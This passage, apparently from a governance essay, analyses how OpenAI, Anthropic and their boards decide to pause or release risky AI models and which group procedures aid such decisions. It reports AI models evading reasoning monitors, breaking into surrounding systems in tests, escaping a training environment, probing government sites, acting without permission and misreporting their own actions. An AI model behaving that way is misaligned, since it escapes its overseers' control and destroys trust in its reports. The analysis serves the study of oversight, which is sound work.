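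The main argument for releasing Astra was that it behaved better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden hacking work, compared with 59% for Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra still failed to refuse about one attempt in 12, and OpenAI relied on other layers of protection to catch those.

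One of the layers, the monitors that read a model's written reasoning, had become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concedes that Astra was less likely than Sol to write anything incriminating in its reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes did. OpenAI released the model because it thought Astra's better behaviour outweighed this weakness. That may be right, but a model that hides its reasoning is also harder to test for good behaviour.

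OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages instead of withholding it or releasing it to everyone at once. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a small set of organisations received the model first, with paying ChatGPT customers and software developers to follow within days. Only a small group of testers could initially use its most advanced hacking abilities. A staged release lets a company learn from early users at lower risk than a full release, but a gap of a few days leaves little time to do so.

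### The second pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI stopped again three weeks after Astra's release. On 25 September it disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites during the summer, and hours later it paused training of its latest models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expected to have to pause again as other problems emerged. The incidents did not appear to expose any private information. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) instead links the pause to an agent that had escaped from a training environment. Both events may have contributed to the pause.

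Three days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, traces the decision to concerns researchers raised during internal testing. The model was more capable than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks alone. But it was not always truthful about what it had done, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

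OpenAI based this decision on a comparison with the model customers already had, rather than on a capability threshold, and found the new model worse in two respects. Making this comparison is easier than judging whether a model could attack many hardened systems, and it gives employees a simple argument for stopping. But a badly behaved model would set a low standard for the next one. Stopping was also easier because OpenAI had released Astra less than a month earlier. A company whose only product had fallen behind would have had more to lose by stopping.

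OpenAI has disclosed little about who made these decisions. None of the four announcements about Astra says who decided, reports a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group or mentions the board's Safety and Security Committee. Jain publicly explained the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra but may not have made it. It is also unclear whether anyone argued for releasing GPT-6.1 Astra or for holding Astra back longer. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company stopped because of its rules, because of a few determined researchers or because Altman wanted to.

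### Anthropic's three kinds of caution

Anthropic has handled uncertain results by delaying a release, adding safeguards and restricting access. In February 2025 it was about to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet when a trial suggested that the model could help terrorists make biological weapons. Time magazine reported in 2026 that five employees studied the results for hours without settling the question. Anthropic held the model back for ten days until it was satisfied that the release was safe. The delay gave the staff time to learn more, and it was short because they knew what they needed to find out.

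In a trial of Claude Opus 4, volunteers wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those with the model scored 63%. Anthropic could not tell whether the model had crossed the company's capability threshold, so it released the model on 22 May 2025 with the stricter safeguards that the threshold would have required. These included automated filters for dangerous requests and tighter security for the model's weights.

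In deciding on Opus 4, Anthropic treated "cannot rule out" as a reason to act, as OpenAI did on 7 August 2026. Anthropic could still release Opus 4 because it had prepared the safeguards beforehand, whereas OpenAI was still building some of the controls it needed for Astra. A company that has prepared gives up less by being cautious, so it can act on weaker evidence. However, the filters could block harmless questions about biology.

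In April 2026 Anthropic offered a preview of Claude Mythos to a limited group of companies and other organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. This was the most cautious of the three decisions, but Anthropic explained in its technical documentation that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction. It released a safer version in June, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes a product executive as saying that the company was being "deliberately more conservative".

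That could mean formal thresholds matter less than the attitudes of the people in charge. But the evidence is one-sided, because companies publicise their caution and rarely announce that they considered a delay and decided against it. Anthropic's account of Mythos also cannot show what the company would have done if a rival had already been selling a similar model.

### Promises made before the crisis

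A company can decide in advance what it will do if a test gives a particular result. This lets executives choose the standard while no launch is at stake, and an employee who wants to stop can point to that commitment instead of having to win an argument. A delay also feels less like a loss if everyone expected it.

Some experimental evidence supports this. In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw asked business students to invest more money in either a product that was doing badly or an alternative. People in such experiments often put more into a failing choice to justify having made it. Students who had set a minimum target beforehand, and agreed to reconsider if the product missed it, were less inclined to keep investing in the failing product. The students had no shares in the product and no rivals, so the result is only a rough guide to AI companies.

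The companies can also change their promises. Eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic amended its security standard to make clear that it did not cover some employees who might steal the model. This may have been a sensible correction, since defending against a sophisticated insider is very hard. But a company that narrows a requirement just before having to meet it will struggle to convince outsiders that the launch did not prompt the change.

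Leaders can weaken a promise without changing its wording by reinterpreting it. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, an online critique of OpenAI's framework, argues that the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement is too permissive, cannot be measured and includes an escape clause. It proposes instead a halt when models can complete half of the tasks that take a human expert two months, as measured by an independent body. That standard would be harder to reinterpret during a crisis, though it could also trigger an unnecessary halt for a model that was good at long tasks but not dangerous.

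OpenAI's framework also allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm that the danger has changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. This is better than an unexplained exception, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met these conditions.

### Whether rivals will wait

Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause partly because less careful rivals might carry on. In the stopping rule, rivals reduce *s*, the share of harm that a pause prevents. Suppose four out of five attackers who could not use the company's model would do the same damage with a competitor's. In the first example, the share would fall from 25% to 5% and the value of the pause would fall from $50 million to $10 million, so the company should release the model.

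The argument that competitors would cause the same harm anyway is strongest for misuse by customers, who can switch to another company. It is much weaker for accidents inside the company. If OpenAI had kept its tests off, no competitor would have broken into Hugging Face in July. Pausing a dangerous test prevents the harm it would cause whatever rivals do, and executives who cite competition as a reason to keep one running have confused accidents with misuse.

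Competition does not make short pauses impossible. OpenAI delayed Astra by some weeks and scrapped its successor without any agreement that others would slow down. Constantin quotes the company as saying that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", though OpenAI has not published an estimate. But a company that paused for a year could lose the customers, staff and investors it needs to stay at the frontier. Executives who expect this may end a pause too early.

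### The call for shared limits

If every leading company stopped at the same point, none would fall behind by stopping. OpenAI proposed this on 30 November 2026 in *People must remain in control of the future*, where Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit.

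They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the measure the week before and published the company's scores. He expected new and possibly transformative abilities once the logarithm of perplexity fell to about 0.68 to 0.7. He suggested that companies agree not to cross a first limit until they had, for example, a successor to the reasoning monitors that Astra could sometimes evade.

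Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, noticed a problem with comparing companies. Models process text in pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. If two equally good models each have a total prediction error of 80 on the same passage, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their average errors per token are 0.80 and 0.64. The second would appear to have crossed Pachocki's range while the first still appeared well short of it. OpenAI employees replied that this is easy to correct, which is true if companies measure error per word or character instead.

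Other objections are harder to answer. In a comment on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a company could deliberately worsen a model's perplexity score while barely reducing the abilities that matter. A limit on the first stage of training would also leave later training unrestricted. Researchers could also keep inventing better methods during a pause and use them all once it ended. Manheim thought perplexity was harder to manipulate than most alternatives but agreed that limiting only the first stage would not be enough. He preferred stopping all training until companies had agreed on rules.

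Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded more warmly. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he published Anthropic's own results and offered to work on shared measures, though he thought that limits based on this measure would need others to make up for its drawbacks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also thought it was a good candidate for use alongside other measures. Pachocki acknowledged that sharing the scores gives competitors useful information, so both companies gave up some advantage to make the proposal credible.

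The bigger gap is enforcement. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not propose a first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh on an opening offer, but without anyone checking compliance, each company would still have to guess whether its rivals had stopped, which the agreement is meant to prevent.

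A law could provide both the checker and the penalty. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the principles for legislation in Amodei's November essay, which include outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. But governments can make the same argument about rivals that companies do. Condon reports that President Trump, asked about AI in September, said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China and intended to stay there.

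## When a board has to overrule the chief executive

Until the law limits what AI companies may do, the main check on a chief executive who refuses to stop is the company's board. Directors are badly placed to act in an emergency because most have other jobs, see the company mainly at board meetings, and get much of their information from the chief executive. In The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, calls the chief executive the board's main source of information about the company. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), her fellow director Tasha McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed.

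Directors may not know that they are missing information. Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. A wrong report about safety is harder to spot than a public launch. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* recounts that in winter 2022 Altman told the board that a safety committee OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one.

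Boards also have few ways to respond. They can ask for reports and pass resolutions, but they depend on the chief executive to carry them out, and their only large power is dismissal. If dismissing a chief executive does as much damage as ten serious deceptions, a board with no smaller power should overlook each deception until it expects, based on the record, more than ten others. It then has to explain why it acted over an incident no worse than the earlier ones. OpenAI's directors had much the same difficulty. Toner testified that they had acted on a pattern of behaviour, with "no one single cause" (Fortune (2026)).

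### How four directors prepared

Much of the evidence about Altman's dismissal comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, brought against the company. Former directors and executives testified under oath. But in May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026), so no court has settled whose account of the events of 2023 is right.

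In autumn 2023 the board had six members: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three directors from outside the company, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. For at least a year, Sutskever had been considering removing Altman. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, his sworn testimony from October 2025, he agrees that he had been waiting for a board whose majority was not obviously friendly to Altman. The departure of several directors had created such a board.

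That October, two executives told the outside directors that they could not trust Altman, and sent screenshots as evidence. Toner says the executives had not felt comfortable speaking up before. She also says Altman lied to other directors to get her off the board, after she co-wrote a paper that seemed to favour Anthropic over OpenAI. Sutskever had his own doubts about the paper and at one point supported removing her.

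At the outside directors' request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

The memo was weaker than its length suggested. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever repeated what she had told him about Altman's and Brockman's earlier jobs without checking it. He did not speak to several people named in the memo as witnesses, and when a lawyer asked why, he said it had not occurred to him. One section concerned whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed a safety review. Sutskever admitted under questioning that he did not know whether it had gone through one. He said he had since learned how much firsthand knowledge matters.

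Many of the memo's fifty-two pages would be wrong if Murati was mistaken about Altman, so they were not independent pieces of evidence. The directors also knew from their own experience that Altman had not told them about ChatGPT's launch or his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund. Those facts were better evidence that he kept things from the board than that he meant to deceive it.

### Five days in November

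*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) and *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) give most of the dates.

| November 2023 | The board | Staff and investors |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 16 | Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and D'Angelo sign a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive | Microsoft, the largest investor, does not know |
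| Friday 17 | Announces that Altman was "not consistently candid" and removes Brockman as chairman | Brockman resigns as president |
| Saturday 18 | Reportedly considers taking Altman back | Investors and employees press for his return |
| Sunday 19 | Stands by its decision and replaces Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch | Murati and Altman exchange text messages through the night about his return |
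| Monday 20 | Sutskever signs a staff letter telling the directors to resign | Microsoft says it will hire Altman and Brockman, and most of OpenAI's staff threaten to follow |
| Tuesday 21 | Agrees to a new board of D'Angelo, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers | Altman returns as chief executive, without a seat on the board |

Sources differ on how many employees signed the letter. Fan and Nguyen report nearly 670 of 700 on the Monday, and Field reports more than 750 within days. Murati signed first, although her complaints had helped bring about the dismissal. Toner testified that Murati had wanted the board to make its decision look legitimate before she would serve, and had not seen that her own support would make it look legitimate.

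Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he had no warning of Altman's removal and could not get clear reasons from the directors afterwards. He called it "amateur city", according to Courthouse News (*Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*). *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that he denied demanding Altman's return and said he was trying to stabilise OpenAI. But whatever Nadella intended, Microsoft's promise of jobs for all OpenAI staff made their threat to leave believable.

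The directors also came under pressure in person. That December, Toner said a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). Sutskever described a meeting in which executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it could be consistent. In principle, a charity set up to benefit humanity might do more good by closing than by carrying on, but the people in the room had jobs to lose, and Toner's reply probably strengthened the case for Altman.

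In another sign of improvisation, Sutskever recalled that the directors discussed a merger that weekend in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. He opposed it, and the talks soon ended over practical obstacles. He then changed sides because he feared the turmoil would destroy the company, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026).

### What the dismissal was about

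The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. Its lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, they found that the decision followed a breakdown of trust between the directors and Altman, and did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

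The OpenAI crisis is evidence about how boards decide under pressure, though the dispute was not over a dangerous model. Safety still played some part. Toner says Altman repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which left directors unable to tell how well those processes worked. Directors can have no particular model in mind and still conclude that they could not rely on the chief executive's word if a dangerous one appeared.

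Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", Wang reports. He called the dismissal a betrayal and said the directors had given him little justification for it, according to Quartz (2026). Toner concedes that Altman had an innocent-sounding explanation for every incident. Murati testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", but she said her concerns were entirely about management (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

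OpenAI did not publish the review itself. According to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024), Taylor, who chaired the new board, said the review had also concluded that the old directors acted in good faith. The review's origin is awkward because Taylor and Summers, who oversaw it, had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, though Sutskever knew of no reason to doubt their independence. The summary is more critical of the old board's methods than of its motives, and the testimony roughly supports this.

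### The directors' choices

Secrecy is the easiest of the four directors' choices to defend. They needed all four votes, because losing one would have left the board tied at three to three. Willison (2023) quotes the writer Gwern's argument that expelling Toner would have given Altman a majority, which he could have used to appoint friendly directors. Expelling her would have required Sutskever's vote, and he had at one point favoured her removal, so the danger was real. Toner says they told almost nobody except their lawyers because Altman would have done everything he could to stop them.

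The directors could have checked the evidence while still hiding the plan from Altman. Shortly before the vote, their lawyers could have questioned two or three of the people named in the memo, when a leak would have had little time to do harm. WilmerHale found that the board acted without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

OpenAI's outside directors had discussed the problem intensively for weeks, and Sutskever had thought about it for much longer, so his testimony that the process was "rushed" because the board was inexperienced is only half right. The directors spent that time deciding whether to dismiss Altman, and apparently very little of it planning for the next day. In 1962, by contrast, Kennedy's advisers used six days of secrecy to draft rival plans and criticise them. No model was out of control at OpenAI, so apart from the risk of a leak, nothing forced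 the board to announce its decision that Friday.

The group's small size made secrecy possible but meant that it knew too little about the staff. Sutskever rarely dealt with Toner or McCauley outside board meetings, and he believed Toner lived at least part of the time in Washington. Even Sutskever, who worked at OpenAI, had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. Groupthink may have contributed, but the mistake can be explained without it, because none of the four seems to have known how employees would react. Someone who managed the staff, or who had removed a popular founder elsewhere, would have been more useful than a fifth director with the same experience as these four.

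The public explanation was probably the board's worst choice. The statement gave employees no example of what Altman had done, though WilmerHale judged it accurate. IAI's *We need to democratize AI* objected that a powerful company was at the mercy of four people who had explained themselves only in the vaguest terms. The directors may have been protecting Murati and others who had spoken in confidence, but they could have cited ChatGPT's launch and the startup fund without exposing anyone. Toner included both among the examples she gave six months later, after most people had made up their minds.

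The board also had no plan for the staff. Toner says employees soon believed they had to choose between Altman's return and the end of the company. Some were about to make a lot of money by selling shares, and others were afraid of retaliation if they opposed him. The directors could at least have foreseen the share sale. They could also have checked before the announcement whether Murati would publicly defend their decision, and chosen someone else if she would not.

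The board might have failed even with better preparation. Microsoft had a strong interest in keeping the people who built the technology, and it could have offered them jobs no matter how well the board explained itself. One case is not enough to tell whether the directors lost because of their mistakes or because they had too little power. The mistakes were easy to avoid, though, so a board has little reason to repeat them.

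### What else the board could have done

The directors could have suspended Altman and hired investigators. That would have given him a hearing and staff a reason to wait. But a suspended chief executive can call employees and investors as easily as a dismissed one, and an undecided board is easier to pressure.

The directors could also have tried to get the information they lacked without removing anyone, for example by requiring the safety committee to report its approvals directly to them. Toner says the board had been trying to set up better structures and processes. By October the directors no longer thought Altman would change. With direct reports, they would at least have known which GPT-4 changes the committee had approved, whether or not Altman was honest.

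The most realistic alternative was the same dismissal with better preparation. The board could have called Nadella shortly before the announcement, published two or three examples and had a permanent successor ready.

In a safety crisis, the board could also overrule the chief executive on a single decision. To delay a release, directors need to show only that the danger is unclear. They do not have to prove that anyone lied or persuade hundreds of employees to accept a new leader. But the order works only if the directors hear about the danger in time and the chief executive obeys.

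### OpenAI's committee since the restructuring

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee now has this smaller power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had held up other models. He said nobody had pushed back. His testimony is reported in Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical review by lawyers and campaigners of the promises OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in October 2025. The testimony is the best evidence that OpenAI's oversight has improved since 2023, because it shows directors using a limited power repeatedly without a crisis.

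OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long, or whether Altman disagreed. A committee can get many short delays that management does not mind and still fail to get the first one that threatens a major launch. The contract that gives the committee a right of approval over the company's safety decisions is also secret.

The information gap has probably narrowed less. The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has its own staff. It is also not known whether anyone told the committee about the warnings that preceded the Hugging Face incident. But OpenAI created an anonymous hotline for employees in 2024, which gives the board one source of information that bypasses the chief executive, and outside assessors could provide another.

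The committee is also less separate from the company than its place in the non-profit suggests. In May, according to Courthouse News, seven of the non-profit's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. Kolter was the only one who did not. OpenAI had promised a second director without a company board seat by late October but had not named one by September. The two directors it added in July sit on both boards, and both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The company's charter requires directors to consider only the mission in safety decisions, which gives them a legal reason to ignore lost sales, but they might not do so.

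If the board had to dismiss Altman again, staff and investors would have more to lose than in 2023. During the trial, OpenAI was valued at $852 billion, and Sutskever put his own stake at about $7 billion. Lawfare concluded from the events of 2023 that meaningful self-regulation through clever corporate forms is an illusion. Kolter's two delays suggest that this conclusion is too strong for ordinary releases, but it hasn't been tested in a confrontation since 2023. Fan and Nguyen conclude instead that the law should require a board-level safety committee at every AI start-up. That would give other boards a smaller power than dismissal, but a committee that hears only from management could still approve a dangerous release in good faith.

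### Anthropic's trustees and founders

Anthropic separates the power to choose directors from share ownership. Under its filing of 26 October 2026 to go public, as Fortune described it that month, the Long-Term Benefit Trust keeps the right to elect a majority of the board. The seven co-founders' holding company has a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The founders keep that vote even if they give away 80% of their equity, as each has pledged to do. They lose it once the number of founders in the holding company has been below three for 90 days.

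Defenders of the arrangement value it mainly because investors cannot vote out directors who put safety before profit. The trustees also hold no equity, so they would lose little from a delayed launch. A board majority chosen by the Trust could dismiss Amodei, and the founders' share alone would not let them replace those directors.

The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita argued after the OpenAI crisis that a company serious about its social purpose must limit the power of both investors and executives, according to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023). Anthropic's structure limits investors much more than executives. The founders include Amodei and other senior executives, so the voting share strengthens some of the people whom the board may have to overrule. Only the Trust checks their power, and its trustees are further from daily events than the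 directors are and rely on the company's briefings, much as OpenAI's directors relied on Altman.

The Trust's power has no end date, but it can change. In 2023, Anthropic said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could amend the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If that provision is still in force and the founders' shares count towards the supermajority, nobody could weaken the Trust against the founders' wishes, and the founders could not do it alone. That protects the Trust from investors as long as the founders support it, but the protection is least certain when the trustees would need it most, in a dispute with the founders.

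OpenAI's staff prevailed over its directors in November 2023 because they could leave together. The staff had no vote on who ran the company, and Microsoft had no seat on the board, so voting rights would not have saved the directors. Anthropic's employees could also leave together if the board dismissed Amodei, and the other founders might lead them out. No public record shows the Trust or its directors overruling management on a safety decision, so it is unclear whether they would try or whether staff would accept it.

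## Procedures that bring disagreement into the discussion

A board is less likely to have to overrule a chief executive if someone argues against a plan before the chief executive has settled on it. Several procedures are meant to ensure this. They take anywhere from ten minutes to weeks, and researchers have tested some far more thoroughly than others.

### Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry

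In devil's advocacy, one person or subgroup has the job of attacking the favoured plan. The Catholic Church introduced the role in 1587 to test candidates for sainthood. In the version that business researchers usually study, half the group writes a recommendation and lists the facts and assumptions behind it. The other half looks for everything wrong with the recommendation but does not propose an alternative. The first half then revises it, and the two halves repeat the process until both can accept the result.

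Critics have to do more in dialectical inquiry than in devil's advocacy, because they must build a rival plan on opposite assumptions. Suppose a company wants to restart a hacking test because it believes the test machines are offline. A devil's advocate would ask how anyone knows that. In dialectical inquiry, the critics would assume that the machines are online and plan what the company should do.

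In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and J. W. Ragan compared dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy with ordinary consensus in groups of business students working on a strategy case. Both methods led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry led to better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more eager to work together again. In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making* (1989), Schweiger and Sandberg found that groups using either method did better work than their average member. This suggests that the methods help groups draw on what their members can already do.

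Later results mostly favour devil's advocacy, the simpler method, over dialectical inquiry. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than an expert's plan presented without a critique, while dialectical inquiry had no clear advantage. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, a study of 25 groups by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, found that devil's advocacy led to better assumptions than dialectical inquiry but took longer.

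Devil's advocacy may also bring out facts that only one member knows. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) found that groups using it did better than groups in free discussion at solving a hidden profile, a problem in which members must pool the facts each holds alone to find the best answer. The groups using devil's advocacy also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. The researchers warn that the benefit may shrink when the facts all members share are more misleading.

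### Assigned and sincere dissent

A devil's advocate is easy to ignore because everyone knows the person is playing a role. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested how much this matters in two experiments, which she describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

In the first experiment, people sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and used computers to discuss how much compensation an injured person should get. Each participant favoured a low sum and saw messages that seemed to come from the other three, though the researchers had written them all. In some groups, one of the three argued for a high sum, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, using the same arguments in both cases. Participants who faced sincere dissent later listed thoughts on both sides of the question, while those who faced a devil's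 advocate listed more thoughts in defence of their own view.

The second experiment, in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), tested whether it helps if people know that the devil's advocate believes the argument. Knowing this did not help participants, who came up with more solutions to a management problem only when the dissenter had not been assigned the role.

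These results don't show that devil's advocacy is useless. The scripted dissenters could not answer questions, and Nemeth measured what individuals thought afterwards rather than what a group decided. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that reading a different opinion and arguing about it may have different effects. Nemeth's account of the first experiment also compares the devil's advocate with a sincere dissenter, so it doesn't show that an advocate is worse than no dissent.

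*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) reports a result similar to Nemeth's, from 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer. Having a member who really preferred another option reduced this bias more than devil's advocacy did, partly because real disagreement made the group less confident.

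A devil's advocate is probably better than no critic, but less useful than a sincere one. A chief executive should look for someone who thinks the plan is wrong, perhaps by asking each team to send its most worried member, and appoint a devil's advocate only if nobody disagrees. Leaders can still overrule sincere critics, as managers overruled the engineers the night before the *Challenger* launch.

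Companies can also lose their sincere critics. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders, who worked on safety at OpenAI for three years, recalls a discussion of whether the company should ever release a model at the Critical level. A senior executive asked whether it might sometimes want to. Saunders and several others argued that OpenAI should commit to never doing so, and the company made that commitment. But Saunders says that many or all of the people who spoke up have since left.

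### Multiple advocacy

In 1972, the American political scientist Alexander George proposed a more elaborate system for presidents, called multiple advocacy. Advisers who favour different options argue in front of the president, who listens like a judge and then decides. A "custodian" manages the debate without taking a side. If one side lacks staff or information, the custodian finds them. If nobody supports an important option, the custodian recruits someone to argue for it.

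George thought the method would work only if the advocates had roughly equal power, information and skill at arguing; the president took part and enforced the rules; and there was enough time for a real debate. These conditions are hard to meet in an AI company. A head of research may have hundreds of staff and a launch date that everyone knows, while the person who wants to delay has a few days of ambiguous test results.

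The method also takes up the leader's time, and advocates who lose may leak the dispute or carry out the decision half-heartedly. A custodian with strong opinions may bias the debate. At OpenAI, the chair of the Safety Advisory Group would be a poor custodian because the group makes its own recommendation. A chief of staff with no responsibility for the launch might do better.

George based the design on historical cases, and most of the evidence for it is still historical. Experiments on devil's advocacy support one part of it, that criticism helps, but they do not test whether a custodian can make a junior researcher as persuasive as a founder.

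### The premortem

In a premortem, people explain a failure that has not happened. The leader describes the plan and then announces that it has failed badly. Everyone privately writes down possible reasons. Members take turns reading out one reason each until the group has recorded them all, and then they look for ways to strengthen the plan. This usually takes an hour or two. A critic doesn't have to oppose the chief executive openly, because everyone has to find faults.

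The common claim that a premortem makes forecasts 30% more accurate is wrong. It comes from a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, which the psychologist Gary Klein cited in a popular 2007 article as showing a 30% improvement in correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. As Collins explains in *The premortem*, people in the study gave about 30% more reasons when they imagined that an event had certainly happened than when they imagined that it might. The researchers did not assess how good the reasons were.

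Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the whole premortem exercise in 2010. They asked 178 students to assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or only its cons. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) also reports a drop in confidence among 53 students who assessed a response to a security breach. In a second experiment, people who did the exercise alone lost about as much confidence as those who did it in groups, so executives who cannot meet could probably do it by message.

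Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident, and neither study shows that they were. In the 2010 study, confidence recovered most in the premortem group after people suggested solutions. This recovery is reasonable if the solutions work, but a group could also reassure itself with weak ones.

The best evidence comes from an experiment in which a panel of experts scored the risks that teams found. Gallop and Bischoff (2016) gave teams of experienced programme managers and engineers 45 minutes to assess a plan for adding a new fuse to a torpedo. Collins reports that teams using a premortem found more risks that were both original and plausible than teams that brainstormed. They were also better at finding unlikely but serious problems that people had missed in the real project on which the exercise was based. The experiment had 101 participants but only about 20 teams.

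Field experience is encouraging but harder to interpret. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 premortems at the Savannah River nuclear site and praised the method, but the reviewers were judging their own practice. In *Improving Planning* (Peabody, 2017), teams of army cadets used premortems in field exercises with little time to plan, so the method does not always need a long meeting.

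A group can also list the dangers without changing its plan. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams at the start of year-long projects. On average, each team found about 18 reasons its game might fail and about 17 remedies. Teams commonly said their game was too complicated, but few simplified it. An AI company could respond to a premortem by adding a monitor when it ought to delay the release. The leader should therefore ask, before the exercise starts, what kind of answer would be enough to stop the plan.

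### Independent written judgements

If members write down their judgements before they talk, nobody can copy the chief executive. Averages and majority votes then benefit from simple arithmetic. Suppose five people must each judge whether a model is dangerous, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

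The group is therefore right about 84% of the time, although no member is right more than 70% of the time. But this gain depends on the members' errors being independent. Suppose a faulty test misleads all five people in one case in five, and each is right 87.5% of the time in the other cases. Each person is still right 70% of the time overall.

| How members' errors are related | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
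|---|---|---|
| Independent | 84% | More than 99.9% |
| A faulty test misleads everyone in one case out of five | 79% | 80% |
| Everyone relies entirely on the same test | 70% | 70% |

Adding people to a discussion does not help if they all make the same mistake. Executives at an AI company probably share many mistakes, because they read the same test results and may ask the same model to summarise them. At least one member of the group should read the original logs, and another should speak to someone who doubts the test.

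Majority voting can also make a group less accurate than its individual members, which is the danger of voting early in a hidden profile. If each member is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right about 32% of the time.

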